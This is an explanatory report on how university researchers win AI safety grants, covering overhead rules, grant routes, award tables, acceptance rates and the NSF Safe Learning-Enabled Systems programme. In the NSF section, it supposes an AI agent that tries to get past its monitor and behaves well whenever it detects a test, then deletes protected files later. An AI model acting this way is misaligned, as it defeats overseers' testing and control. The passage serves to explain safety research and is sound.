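Some universities charge no overhead on gifts, because a donor asks for less in return than the sponsor of a research contract. In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy offered to consider paying through a university's gift office if this would bring overhead within the 10% limit. Applicants who preferred this had to say so in their proposal, and the funder's staff would settle the details with the university after approval. OpenAI also expected to pay universities mostly through gifts, but still asked grantees for a short progress email every quarter. A gift usually gives the funder less power to enforce a plan, so it suits a grantee the funder trusts or a project with results that are easy to check.

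Not all universities still exempt gifts from overhead. Harvard's pilot also charges 15% on spending from gifts, but it exempts direct student support. If half of a $300,000 gift went on qualifying support, the charge would be 15% of the other $150,000, or $22,500. That is 7.5% of the total, which is below Coefficient's limit. The charge stays within 10% as long as at least a third of the spending qualifies. An ordinary grant led by a professor gets no such exemption for students' pay, so overhead on the same work could be twice as high if a grant funded it.

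Open Philanthropy explained the gift route in the public Q&A below its call. But Hallam would also need to know how her university treats gifts. The research office and the gift office are often separate, and she would have to speak to both before finalizing her budget.

Awards for computing alone are simpler. If the funder gives credits or pays the provider directly, the money never enters the university's accounts. The 2025 call offered money for cloud computing, access to commercial models and data from human participants, with faster decisions for some of these requests. Computing awards can be as small as the $1,500 the LTFF gave Joshua Clymer to rent graphics processors for his first technical safety project. The project tested whether models that learn to follow instructions on easy tasks also follow them on hard ones. According to Zhang and colleagues, models do not naturally do so.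 Clymer's team published the paper and the benchmark.

Renting computers through an ordinary federal grant can be expensive because universities usually charge overhead on cloud services, while equipment is exempt. At a 55% rate, $100,000 of cloud time would add $55,000 in overhead, while $100,000 of servers would add none. Under Coefficient's cap, either would add at most $10,000. Computing awards are among the easiest for an outsider to find, since companies advertise them widely, but they don't pay the student who runs the experiments.

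In a teaching buy-out, a grant pays part of a professor's salary and the department releases her from a course. Suppose Hallam earns $140,000 for the academic year and her department charges an eighth of that, $17,500, for one course. If a temporary lecturer costs $8,000, the department keeps $9,500, which it can spend on what overhead would have paid for. The charge counts as a direct cost, so the 10% limit doesn't apply to it. A funder may well think the charge is worthwhile if Hallam's time is the scarce resource, but might prefer to pay for more of a postdoc's time if the postdoc would do most of the work anyway.

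A funder can also give a small grant directly to a person who works with a professor. In 2023 the LTFF paid Zachary Furman $40,000 for six months in Daniel Murfet's research group at the University of Melbourne, and Nathaniel Monson $70,000 for six months of study with advice from a professor at the University of Maryland. The professor gets a temporary colleague without managing a grant. However, the junior researcher usually has to apply, and people who know about such funds are more likely to approach a professor already known in AI safety.

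In the most ambitious arrangement, an outside charity hires staff and buys equipment for a university group. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) did this for Stuart Russell's centre at UC Berkeley. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $705,000 to BERI over two years, which included two years of general help for the centre and one year of support for machine learning researchers employed by BERI. A later Open Philanthropy grant of $1,126,160 paid for BERI to set up a computing cluster for the centre and hire a part-time administrator to run it.

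Such a charity does not have to follow a university's rules on hiring and purchasing, and the university cap on overhead does not apply to it. It can offer a programmer a contract or order processors without waiting for a central office. But it has its own administrative costs, and the university may still provide desks, electricity and network access without receiving overhead for them. Hallam's university might object to staff on its premises whom it does not employ, or want an agreement on who owns the equipment and results.

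Outside researchers are least likely to know about this last arrangement. University research offices have little reason to suggest sending a grant to another organisation, and Open Philanthropy's call mentioned gifts but not BERI. Russell's centre already had a large grant from the same funder. Hallam could write to BERI or a similar charity herself, but the charity would need money to take on her lab and might well have to ask Coefficient for it.

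## Grants that university researchers have won, and how often

University researchers have won AI safety grants ranging from about $100,000 to nearly $12 million. The table lists eight of the best-documented awards, all made by Coefficient Giving when it was called Open Philanthropy. The last column includes only publicly documented contact.

| Recipient | Amount | Date | Route | Documented earlier contact |
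|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell's centre, UC Berkeley | $5.56 million over five years | 2016 | Direct talks | Several conversations with the funder; a grant from the Future of Life Institute |
| The same centre | $11.96 million over five years | 2021 | Renewal | Existing grantee |
| Jacob Steinhardt, UC Berkeley | $2.59 million over three years | May 2025 | Follow-on grant for computing | The funder's support in March 2022 |
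| Percy Liang, Stanford | $2.94 million | 2023–24 | Call for agent benchmarks | Commented on a draft of the call |
| Tatsunori Hashimoto, Stanford | $880,000 over two years | Around 2024 | Not stated | Commented on a draft of the call |
| Karthik Narasimhan, Princeton | $1.05 million | May 2024 | Call for agent benchmarks | None |
| Arvind Narayanan, Princeton | $863,000 | 2023–24 | Call for agent benchmarks | None |
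| Graham Neubig, Carnegie Mellon | $547,000 | 2023–24 | Call for agent benchmarks | None |

Three of the seven professors had no documented contact with the funder or the EA community before their awards. Together they received about $2.5 million, or 9% of the money in the table. They may have had undocumented contact, since nobody keeps a public record of who has met a grantmaker at a conference.

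### The two Berkeley groups

Russell got his grant through discussions with Open Philanthropy rather than by answering a call for proposals. They had already discussed support for his work several times when Open Philanthropy decided to make AI a major priority for 2016, and they then discussed a new centre. Open Philanthropy chose him partly because he shared its concern about advanced AI. The first grant was about $1.1 million a year, less than Russell thought the centre could spend. Open Philanthropy estimated a 50% chance that, two years later, the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers would think the centre had a reasonably good reputation. The renewal, described in Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*, more than doubled the annual amount, to about $2.4 million.

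Few professors could get funding the way Russell did, but his centre brought in others. Seven more academics from Berkeley, Cornell and the University of Michigan, including a psychologist, joined the original proposal as co-investigators or collaborators. A professor could have joined at Russell's invitation without ever speaking to the funder. One of the seven, Anca Dragan, runs Berkeley's InterACT Lab, which later received $775,000 directly from Open Philanthropy.

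Steinhardt's award pays for computing that his students and other Berkeley affiliates can also use for safety research, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Compute Resources for AI Safety Research*. A Berkeley colleague could therefore test a good idea without applying to anyone in the EA community, whereas Ruth Hallam, in Ohio, would have to find her own money for the same experiment.

### The call for benchmarks of AI agents

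In late 2023 Open Philanthropy invited proposals for benchmarks that would measure how well AI agents do real work. By July 2024 it had awarded $25 million in grants and closed the call. Academics, nonprofits and individuals could all apply, and companies could receive money for a specific project. Open Philanthropy expected each grant to be $300,000 to $3 million, for work lasting six months to two years.

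It defined an agent as a language model connected to a program that carries out the actions the model chooses, for example in a web browser, and returns the results to the model. Each project had to produce a set of tasks for such agents and the results of testing at least one agent on them.

Open Philanthropy hoped that better benchmarks would help settle a disagreement about AI agents. Some experts expected agents to outperform human professionals at virtually all tasks within five to twenty years. Others thought that narrow tests and anecdotes had inflated expectations, and that the technology would have a modest effect on a few sectors before it ran into basic limits. The benchmarks of the time could not settle it. In a 2022 forecasting tournament on catastrophic risks, sceptical and worried experts predicted the same scores on two standard tests, one of school mathematics and one of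 general knowledge, so those scores would give neither side a reason to change its mind.

Suppose a sceptic sees a 10% chance that agents will soon do most office work, and a worried expert sees an 80% chance. Both agree that agents would pass a better test with probability 0.9 if they are on course to do so, and 0.1 if they are not. By Bayes' rule, a pass multiplies each person's odds by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and a failure divides them by 9.

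| | Sceptic | Worried expert |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 10% | 80% |
| After a pass | 50% | 97% |
| After a failure | 1% | 31% |
| After a pass on a weaker test (0.6 against 0.4) | 14% | 86% |

A pass on the good test greatly changes the sceptic's view, and a failure greatly changes the worried expert's. The weaker test leaves them disagreeing about as much as before. The calculation also assumes that they agree beforehand on what a pass would mean. Open Philanthropy was wary of tests built on chess or video games because it expected sceptics and enthusiasts to draw very different conclusions from the same score.

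Open Philanthropy put the most weight on benchmark tasks that come up in real professions. It wanted the hardest ones to take a human expert at least a few hours, so that an agent able to do them would clearly matter to the economy or pose a serious danger. Scores also had to rise gradually as agents improved, perhaps through partial credit, to give people some warning. To get benchmarks like this, it would accept ones with only ten or twenty tasks, tasks that cost thousands of dollars to run, and scoring by human judges.

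Applicants did not need to hold any particular opinion of AI risk. Open Philanthropy had a reason to fund sceptics, since other sceptics might dismiss an alarming result from a laboratory known to worry about AI. But it excluded tests of fairness, ethics or whether models refuse harmful requests, along with better agent designs and tools for doctors or translators, so many academics who study the harms of AI would have had nothing to submit.

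Two of the largest known awards went to tests of hacking ability. Open Philanthropy gave Liang's project nearly the maximum, and it gave $2.08 million to a team led by Alex Leader, Dan Zhao and He He, according to its *New York University LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark*. The complaints about helping to make AI more capable concerned the smaller awards to Narasimhan and Neubig. The five university awards known to come from the call total $7.5 million, about 30% of what it paid out. Universities may have received more, since this counts only the awards identified here. The call also funded the Center for Open Science, a nonprofit, which won $1.7 million to test whether models can evaluate and replicate scientific research, according to Open Philanthropy's *Center for Open Science LLM Research Benchmark*.

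Hashimoto's award paid for a large experiment on how well agents come up with ideas for machine learning research. It is less certain to have come from the call, because Open Philanthropy did not attribute it to the call, but its subject and size would both fit.

Open Philanthropy thanked 13 outside experts for comments on the draft call, including Liang, Hashimoto, the Princeton computer scientist Sanjeev Arora, and Florian Tramèr, one of FAR.AI's grantees. Liang and Hashimoto had an early view of what the staff wanted, and the staff knew who they were. But commenting on a draft does not make someone an effective altruist, and funders should consult people who know the subject.

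The staff also knew some of the winners' papers. As examples of eligible work, the call cited WebArena, a set of web tasks from Neubig's group, and MLAgentBench, which Liang co-wrote. It cited ReAct, a well-known agent design that Narasimhan co-wrote, as an example of ineligible work, because the call was for better tests of agents rather than better agents. A grantmaker who has read someone's papers doesn't need a mutual friend to vouch for them. Any academic can gain this advantage, but only by having already published on the funder's topic, so the staff would not have read Hallam's papers on software monitors.

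### Arvind Narayanan's grant

Narayanan's award is the most informative of the eight because he has publicly argued against the view of AI behind most of this funding. In March 2023, he and his doctoral student Sayash Kapoor criticised an open letter, signed by thousands of people, that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. They said it focused on speculative dangers at the expense of real ones. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and expect its effects to take decades. They doubt that controlling a superintelligence is a useful way to think about the problem, and would rather make society resilient to many kinds of harm. In the same year, researchers at the Princeton centre he directs advised the federal government to prioritise the spread of AI technologies and to invest in open models (Princeton CITP (2025)). Many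 people in AI safety are wary of open models because nobody can withdraw one that turns out to be dangerous.

He criticized the open letter months before the benchmark call, so Open Philanthropy could easily have known about his criticism. Open Philanthropy still recommended $863,143 for his project, a benchmark of how well AI can do AI research and development.

Whether agents can do AI research is central to the disagreement. If they can, each generation could help build the next, and progress might become too fast for safety work to keep up. The call listed a large acceleration of research, especially AI research, among the top priorities for benchmarks to predict. People who expect slow progress have as much reason to want a good test as people who fear fast progress. If agents did well on a test Narayanan had designed, his fellow sceptics would find the result harder to dismiss. If they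 did badly, worried readers might suspect that he had made the tasks too hard, but they could inspect the tasks and dispute particular ones.

Nothing in the public record suggests that Narayanan had personal ties to the effective altruist community, though he had professional links to people whom the funder consulted. Kapoor (2025), a list of Kapoor's publications, includes two 2024 papers that Narayanan and Liang wrote with others, at least one of them on how to govern open models. Arora works in Narayanan's department. Such links are hard for a senior computer scientist at Princeton to avoid and have nothing to do with effective altruism, but they would have made it easy for a grantmaker to get an opinion of him.

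His case is therefore good evidence that a researcher can win a grant without sharing the funder's beliefs, but weak evidence that a little-known researcher can. A funder with strong views on catastrophic risk gave a prominent critic of those views a substantial sum for a well-defined product. It might not have done the same for an unknown critic or a more open-ended project. One award also cannot show how sceptics fare in general, because nobody outside Coefficient knows how many others applied.

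The same list includes CORE-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether agents can reproduce the computational results of published papers. Kapoor and Narayanan are among its authors. CORE-Bench resembles the project that Open Philanthropy described, but Kapoor's list does not show who funded it.

By May 2026 Narayanan had closer links with people in AI safety. He, Kapoor and fifteen others published a paper on testing AI in open-ended, real-world conditions, which introduced a project named CRUX (Princeton University's *Arvind Narayanan introduces CRUX, a platform to evaluate frontier AI capabilities* (2026)). One co-author, Helen Toner, had also commented on the draft benchmark call. Someone who classified grantees by their current collaborators might therefore count Narayanan as an insider, although this collaboration came after the award. Because grants create ties, a fair study of access has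 to record each person's ties when they applied.

### Awards since the 2025 technical safety call

The technical safety call of February 2025 should have produced the largest group of university awards so far. But Coefficient does not appear to have published a list of the winners or the number of applications, even though Open Philanthropy said one aim of the call was to gauge demand. The call also offered start-up packages for new professors, but none are easy to find in public sources. Some of the awards to universities may be start-up packages under another name.

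Two awards probably came from the call. In December 2025 Pascal Poupart of the University of Waterloo and Sriram Ganapathi of Carleton University, both in Canada, received $412,500 over two years, according to the University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025). They study systems in which one program coordinates several AI agents. Their method, constraint learning, infers rules from examples of safe and unsafe behaviour, so nobody has to write every rule in advance. They plan to build a dataset of these examples and use it to train the coordinating program.

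The university's announcement gives the example of an insurance company that wants agents to handle claims but worries that they will invent facts or leak private data. It does not mention agents with hostile goals, though the proposal may have read differently, since a press office writes for the public. Even so, unstated rules are a problem both for an insurer and for anyone trying to control a deceptive model, and Coefficient funded work that serves both. The announcement mentions no earlier contact with the funder.

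The other award is closer to Hallam's position. Huan Sun, a computer scientist at Ohio State University, won it in 2025 for work on the weaknesses of language models, including the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned that A is B cannot answer that B is A. Granted AI's copy of the university's announcement repeats a passage from the technical safety call almost word for word, which suggests that the award came from that call. Earlier that year, Sun had won a grant from Schmidt Sciences for protecting computer-operating agents from attacks. She and her colleagues Yu Su and Zhiqiang Lin received $500,000 from Schmidt, according to Ohio State's *Event Recap* of a session introducing both funders to the faculty.

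Sun may have won the two awards in that order by chance. But a grant from a foundation that academics already know gives a funder that doesn't know the applicant some of the reassurance a mutual acquaintance would. It also shows that the applicant had begun safety work before asking Coefficient for money. Ohio State says its faculty have won over $800,000 in total from Coefficient, so a public university in the Midwest can do reasonably well.

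### How concentrated the money is

A complete count of university awards would have to start with Coefficient's public grants database. Of 25 consecutive AI entries from around the start of 2025 that Open Philanthropy listed there, seven were grants to universities. One of the seven had no recorded amount. The other six totaled $11.4 million, or 41% of the $27.9 million recorded for the 25 entries.

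Most of the university money went to two large programmes. MIT received $3.6 million for research on trends in AI and their effects. Oxford received $5.4 million over four years to create a technical AI governance programme, whose activities include supporting postgraduates, according to Open Philanthropy. The other four grants with known amounts came to about $2.4 million, under 9% of the total, and one of those paid for a training camp. Twenty-five entries are also too few to estimate precisely what share of grants usually goes to universities. If they were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 48%.

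Counting grants by the recipient's name will miss some academics. Daniel Kang, a professor at the University of Illinois, is listed in the same period under his own name, with $680,000 for research on benchmarks. The InterACT Lab received a further $59,400 through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. Counting by subject can also miss awards. The database lists an $885,000 award to the University of Texas at Austin under global catastrophic risks, although the money paid for AI safety research and field-building. Christian Tarsney and Brad Knox led that work, and the money came as a gift, according to Longterm Wiki's *University of Texas at Austin — AI Safety Research*.

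The next table adds up 18 awards to universities whose amounts are public: the eight in the first table, the New York University and Waterloo awards, the six from the database stretch, and two smaller ones. Longterm Wiki's *Princeton University — Scalable Oversight Research* records $100,000 for Jason Lee's work on supervising AI systems that are hard for people to check, and its *Stanford University — AI Alignment Research (Barrett and Viteri)* records $153,820 for Clark Barrett and a student. The table counts only money paid to universities, so it leaves out the $2 million that Open Philanthropy gave to Mila, a research institute in Montreal. It also leaves out Ohio State because its total is approximate.

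| University | Awards | Total | Named leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| UC Berkeley | 5 | $21.0 million | Russell, Steinhardt |
| Oxford | 1 | $5.4 million | None |
| Stanford | 3 | $4.0 million | Liang, Hashimoto, Barrett |
| MIT | 1 | $3.6 million | None |
| New York University | 1 | $2.1 million | Leader, Zhao, He |
| Princeton | 3 | $2.0 million | Narasimhan, Narayanan, Lee |
| Texas at Austin | 1 | $0.9 million | Tarsney, Knox |
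| Illinois | 1 | $0.6 million | None |
| Carnegie Mellon | 1 | $0.5 million | Neubig |
| Waterloo, with Carleton | 1 | $0.4 million | Poupart, Ganapathi |
| All | 18 | $40.5 million | 16 people |

Berkeley received just over half of the money, and 43% of the total went to Russell's centre there. Berkeley, Oxford, Stanford, MIT, Princeton and Carnegie Mellon received 90% between them. At least 13 of the 18 awards date from late 2023 to the end of 2025, but the two largest are the grants to Russell's centre from 2016 and 2021.

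Large grants to famous professors are easier to find, so this sample of awards is probably more lopsided than the true distribution. Coefficient made more than 200 technical grants in 2025, and some of those missing here went to less prominent universities.

Leading departments would also win a large share under a fair system, because they employ many of the people who publish on language models and their students can run difficult experiments. Government science funding is concentrated too. But Berkeley, Stanford and Oxford also have strong EA communities, so researchers at prestigious universities tend to have EA ties as well. Separating the effects of prestige and ties would require comparing, say, Berkeley with an equally strong department in a city with no such community, and ten universities are too few for that comparison.

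The totals also depend heavily on which calls were open. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* found $28 million of technical safety grants in 2024, 68% of it for evaluations and benchmarks. The analyst, an outsider, spent a few hours on the database and sorted most grants by title alone, and Coefficient's own total for the year is $46 million. Still, the pattern fits a year dominated by the benchmark call, which gave professors who built benchmarks a good chance to apply but left those who worked on the theory of learning waiting.

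### How often applicants succeed

The Long-Term Future Fund published acceptance rates for several periods before it closed. It usually gave one rate that counted desk rejections and a higher one that left them out. A desk rejection is a refusal without a full evaluation, typically because the application is clearly outside the fund's scope.

| Period | Approved or funded | Share of all applications | Share excluding desk rejections |
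|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | 13 of 91 | 14% | Not given |
| Early 2021, forecast | 20–30 of 129 | 16–23% | 21–31% |
| Late 2021 | 34 grantees | Not given | 54% |
| January 2022 to April 2023 | 327 paid | 37.4% | 50.0% |
| May 2023 to March 2024 | 159 of 825 | 19.3% | 23.7% |

The first two rows come from *The Long-Term Future Fund has room for more funding, right now* (abergal, 2021), a forum post in which Asya Bergal made a forecast partway through the second round. The Long-Term Future Fund reported the 54% in its account of late 2021. If it desk-rejected about a quarter of applications then, as it had earlier in the year, it accepted around 40% of all applications. The fourth row comes from *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023).

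The last row, from Zhang and colleagues, gives the latest published figure. Applicants' chances had halved since the previous period. The fund was short of money in 2023 and had raised its standards. Desk rejections do not explain the drop, because their share fell from 25% to about 19%. The fund approved 159 grants but paid 141.

Its successor may soon publish newer data. In *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, the new team promised a first quarterly report before the end of 2026, with breakdowns by subject and size of grant. The team did not promise to report an acceptance rate or applicants' ties to the effective altruist network.

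None of these rates is for professors alone. The late-2021 grants included money for an undergraduate degree in biology, a blog, and a campaign to change how American cities vote. Only two of the public grants paid for staff on a named professor's project. One gave $27,000 to Nick Wilson, a professor of public health at the University of Otago in New Zealand, to study which islands could feed themselves after a nuclear war or a huge volcanic eruption. The other gave $250,000, through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, for Philip Thomas to hire a software developer for a year.

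Thomas works on Seldonian algorithms, a kind of machine learning in which the user states a safety or fairness requirement and the algorithm meets it with high probability. This work developed in academia, outside the forums. Evan Hubinger, who evaluated the application, liked the general framework but was less excited about the existing algorithms. His main worry was that Thomas had very little experience of hiring and managing engineers. The fund supported Thomas despite these reservations, and Hubinger and the Berkeley charity both helped him with hiring and management, which a science agency would rarely do.

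A student can also bring money to a university group. Chad DeChant was in the last year of a doctorate at Columbia and had changed supervisors to study how AI agents might report accurately on their own actions. His new supervisor had no grant to pay him, and the fund gave him $90,000 to finish. Such an award would count as a grant to an individual, although the department also benefited.

UK AISI funded 60 projects in the first round of the British government's Alignment Project. That is 59% of the 101 applicants it shortlisted, but at most 7.5% of the more than 800 who applied. The lower figure is the relevant one for a researcher deciding whether to spend an afternoon on the first form, while the higher one applies only after shortlisting.

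### Why a list of winners is not enough

Even if few outside researchers appear among Coefficient's published grants, their chance of winning one could have been high or low, depending on how many applied. For example, if a funder made 20 grants, 16 to people it knew and four to outsiders, those four could be most of the outsiders who applied or a small fraction of them.

| Number who applied | Success rate of known applicants | Success rate of outsiders |
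|---|---|---|
| 80 known, 20 outsiders | 20% | 20% |
| 40 known, 200 outsiders | 40% | 2% |
| 160 known, 8 outsiders | 10% | 50% |

In the first case, the funder treats the groups alike, so the obvious way to fund more outsiders is to tell more of them about the call. In the second, more publicity would mostly lead to more rejections. In the third, outsiders do much better than people the funder knows, perhaps because only the most confident outsiders apply.

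Even a published success rate could hide a difference between known applicants and outsiders if it leaves out desk rejections. Suppose 100 known applicants and 200 outsiders apply. Staff desk-reject 10 of the known applicants and 120 of the outsiders, then fund a fifth of those who remain, which makes 18 and 16 grants. Both groups succeed 20% of the time if desk rejections are left out, but the rates are 18% and 8% if they are counted. Leaving them out is fair if the 120 outsiders sent off-topic proposals, such as chest X-ray software, but counting them gives a more accurate picture if a hurried reader rejected good proposals because they used unfamiliar words. A funder could check which happened by having someone reread a sample of its desk rejections with the names removed.

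Counting applicants is also becoming harder. Where applicants agreed, the fund's managers have passed almost all of its applications on to the shared platform Lightcone Commons (*Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*). One funder can now reject a proposal that another funds, so adding up the two funders' figures would count the applicant twice.

A success rate hardly applies to many of Coefficient's grants, because its staff find most grantees themselves, as they did Russell, and nobody else may have applied for the same money. If they approach ten professors and fund eight, the success rate is 80%, but that figure leaves out researchers like Hallam, whom they didn't approach. To learn whether such researchers have a fair chance, one would need to know whom the staff considered approaching as well as who applied.

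## Grants awarded through peer review and by other funders

Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to the National Science Foundation (NSF) for a programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. NSF ran the competition and picked the winners, much as it does for its other grants. In 2023 a researcher like Ruth Hallam could therefore compete for Open Philanthropy's money without its staff assessing her. The programme is the clearest example of a funder in the effective altruist community leaving selection to academics.

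### How NSF ran the competition

NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) called for proposals on the safety of systems with a machine learning component, such as self-driving cars. It offered $20 million over two deadlines, in May 2023 and January 2024. Open Philanthropy's grant was a quarter of that amount. A team could request up to $800,000 over three years, or up to $1.5 million over four years if it tested its methods on an actual system.

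Accredited American colleges and universities, including community colleges, could apply, as could nonprofit research organisations. An institution could submit any number of proposals, but each researcher could join only one per deadline. Employees of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could not take part in any proposal, even by writing a letter of support.

The usual 15 pages had to include four labelled sections, and NSF returned any proposal that lacked one of them without review. Hallam might have filled them in like this:

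- **Components.** The parts of the system and why they suit it. She would describe an AI agent that edits files and the monitor that watches it.
- **Rationale.** What safety means for the whole system, in plain language but precisely, with error bounds. She might promise that the agent deletes a protected file in at most one task in 10,000.
- **Safety Plan.** The conditions under which the promise holds, and a technique for measuring how well the system keeps it.
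- **Validation.** The simulations, prototypes or real systems on which she would test it.

An NSF programme officer then chose reviewers, usually three to ten outside experts in the fields the proposal drew on. Applicants could suggest reviewers or list people they would rather avoid. The officer weighed the reviewers' advice and made a recommendation to a division director. Applicants got the reviews word for word, without the reviewers' names, and an explanation of the decision. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could observe the process and read the proposals, panel summaries and unsigned reviews, but had no vote.

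NSF set no limit on overhead, so universities could charge their negotiated federal rates instead of Open Philanthropy's 10%. It also barred applicants from offering to cover part of a project's costs, so a rich university could not improve its bid that way.

### What the programme paid for

NSF announced $10.9 million for 11 projects in the first round, just under $1 million each.

| Main topic | Projects | Universities |
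|---|---|---|
| Vehicles, robots, power grids and other autonomous systems | 5 | Princeton; Virginia Tech with UC Berkeley; Illinois with South Carolina; Virginia; Nebraska with Augusta |
| Reinforcement learning and control with safety guarantees | 3 | Michigan with Arizona State and Ohio State; Pennsylvania; Pennsylvania with UC Berkeley |
| Generative AI | 2 | Harvard; UCLA with Illinois |
| Recognising unfamiliar data | 1 | Wisconsin |

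Open Philanthropy filed its grant under potential risks from advanced AI, and the call allowed proposals on that subject. The failures it was intended to prevent included a system "competently achieving unintended objectives", which is close to how AI safety researchers describe a misaligned model. The call also mentioned reverse-engineering the internal logic of learned models, but none of the 11 public summaries describes such work, and only two of the projects are about generative AI.

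Harvard's project came closest. Its title mentions AI safety in the "near and long term", and the researchers wanted mathematical assurance that systems like ChatGPT would behave as intended. The UCLA and Illinois team planned to check the safety of AI programs that generate sequences, and listed alignment with human values among the benefits, along with less bias and fewer unexpected failures. The other nine dealt mostly with machines that fail by accident. Virginia's team, for instance, looked for rare but realistic traffic situations that make self-driving software crash.

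Some of those nine used methods that a community funder would recognise. Princeton's researchers were building a supervisor that watches a robot and steps in when it is about to do something unsafe. Hallam's monitors do roughly the same for software, except that the software, unlike the robot, may try to get past them.

That difference affects what a test can prove. If a team runs *n* tasks and sees no failures, it can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most *p* only if (1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which requires *n* to be at least about 3/*p*. For Hallam's promise of one in 10,000, that is about 30,000 tasks. This reasoning works for a drone in gusty weather if the test weather resembles the real weather. But an agent that behaves well whenever it detects signs of a test could pass all 30,000 tasks and delete the files a week later. A project could therefore meet NSF's standard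 of rigour without addressing the donor's main worry.

### The second round and the end of the programme

NSF does not appear to have announced the second-round awards together. CPS-VO, a website for researchers who study computer-controlled physical systems, lists two awards that run from October 2024 to September 2027. Tianyi Zhang of Purdue leads one, on testing and repairing autonomous vehicle software in near-collisions. Kyriakos Vamvoudakis of Georgia Tech leads the other, on combining learning methods that use a model of the environment with methods that do not. Neither project shifts the programme's focus towards advanced AI.

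NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* page is now labelled "archived", with no explanation. The programme probably lapsed on schedule. The call had only two deadlines, and HigherGov's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a commercial listing of federal grants, gives an archive date of 15 February 2024, a month after the second. There is no public information on whether anyone tried to renew it. A year later Open Philanthropy put eight times as much money into its own technical safety call and made the funding decisions itself.

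NSF's grantees met in Philadelphia in February 2025. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI (2025)* records that most of them came from control theory, cyber-physical systems or formal methods (the mathematical checking of software and hardware). Rajeev Alur of the University of Pennsylvania, who organised the meeting, also invited specialists in learning theory and language processing, areas the organisers also considered critical. The participants distinguished three kinds of safety, concerning a system's physical or logical state, its resistance to attackers, and its effects on people, none of which obviously covers a model with harmful goals of its own.

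The listed participants came from universities, NSF and a few research companies, and none came from Open Philanthropy or an AI safety nonprofit. Still, the academic and AI safety literatures had begun to mix. The report cites FAR.AI founder Adam Gleave's work on data poisoning and a study of latent adversarial training, Paul Denner's method.

### What a donor gives up

When Open Philanthropy handles a grant itself, its staff can ask an applicant to change the experiment, double the budget or drop half the plan. When it funded research through NSF, it could influence the wording of the call for proposals but had no say after that. If a review panel chose a drone project over a language model project, Open Philanthropy could not ask the drone team to study a language model instead.

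In return, the donor got reviewers it did not have to find, at a time when its technical team had one full-time grantmaker. The gift may also have drawn public money into the field, and the value of the arrangement depends heavily on how much. Suppose the donor considers a share *f* of the programme relevant to its concerns, and its $5 million caused NSF to add *x* million dollars that would otherwise have gone to unrelated research. Then the gift paid for *f*(5 + *x*) million dollars of relevant work. The table assumes that all the projects cost the same and that the full $20 million was spent.

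| Projects the donor counts as relevant | NSF added $15 million because of the gift | NSF would have spent its $15 million on the same programme anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 11 | $3.6 million | $0.9 million |
| 5 of 11 | $9.1 million | $2.3 million |

The comparison is with $5 million of relevant grants that the donor picks itself. A donor who counts only the two generative AI projects does worse through NSF in either column. A donor who also counts three of the monitoring and guarantee projects does better through NSF if the gift drew in at least $6 million. Nobody has published what NSF would have done without the gift. The calculations also leave out staff time, which would favour NSF, and overhead, which would favour direct grants.

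Donors with unusual priorities have a general reason to be cautious about review panels, which tend to reward work they know how to judge. A control theorist can check a proof that a drone stays away from the ceiling, but has no settled way to assess a plan for catching a model that conceals its aims. NSF's procedure can strengthen this tendency because the officer picks reviewers from the fields the proposals come from, so most of the reviewers will be control theorists if most of the proposals are from that field.

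One remedy is a stricter call for proposals, and NSF's was strict in places. It excluded projects that would make a system safer only by making it more accurate, and all research on securing systems against adversaries. The second exclusion ruled out Denner's work on malicious changes to images, although many academic reviewers would have liked it. Hallam's case was less clear. A panel might have accepted her if it read "adversaries" as outside attackers, or excluded her if it thought the word included an agent that tries to evade its monitor.

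The rest of the call was broad. It listed health care, criminal justice, finance and cyber-physical systems as suitable settings, so a panel that funded self-driving cars was following the call. The call also came out three months after ChatGPT, and the first deadline was three months later, when few academics had a language model project ready. The list of winners is therefore weak evidence that panels are timid. A donor that wanted work on language models could have required it, as Open Philanthropy's 2025 call largely did.

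A call can only determine which proposals are eligible, though. Reviewers still rank them and may put the most conventional ones at the top. A public agency may also refuse to run a competition as narrow as the donor wants, since it has to serve its own field.

### Philanthropic and company programmes

In 2015, the Future of Life Institute gave about $7 million to 37 projects, chosen from nearly 300 applications after review by outside experts. Elon Musk paid for most of it. Open Philanthropy followed the review, decided that there were more good proposals than money, and added about $1.2 million. It could therefore see the proposals before committing any money, which it could not do with NSF. The institute has since funded fellowships for PhD students and postdocs. The PhD fellowships cover tuition and a stipend, which suits a professor who has a promising student but no grant.

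Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, combines outside review with considerable control by its staff. Schmidt Sciences' *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025) announced 27 projects, averaging about $370,000 each. The programme aimed partly to make more use of academic expertise. The winners included Yoshua Bengio of the Mila institute in Montreal, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon and Arvind Narayanan. The winners also got computing from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and access to OpenAI's models.

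In its more ambitious 2026 call, Schmidt Sciences offered up to $1 million in one tier and $1–5 million or more in the other, for one to three years, to universities and nonprofits anywhere in the world. Overhead could not exceed 10%. Staff and external reviewers were to judge the proposals together, looking for a plausible argument that the work would reduce risks from the most advanced models, in effect a theory of change. The call listed common reasons for rejection, including vague methods and benchmarks with no good argument that they measure what they are supposed to.

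Outsiders can learn a lot from the list, but two of the call's preferences are harder on newcomers. It favoured collaborations between several laboratories, and in the larger tier it gave priority to projects that were the lead researcher's main focus. Hallam, whose laboratory was busy with other work, would have done better in the smaller tier. Applications closed in May and decisions were due in the summer, but the foundation does not appear to have announced the winners widely.

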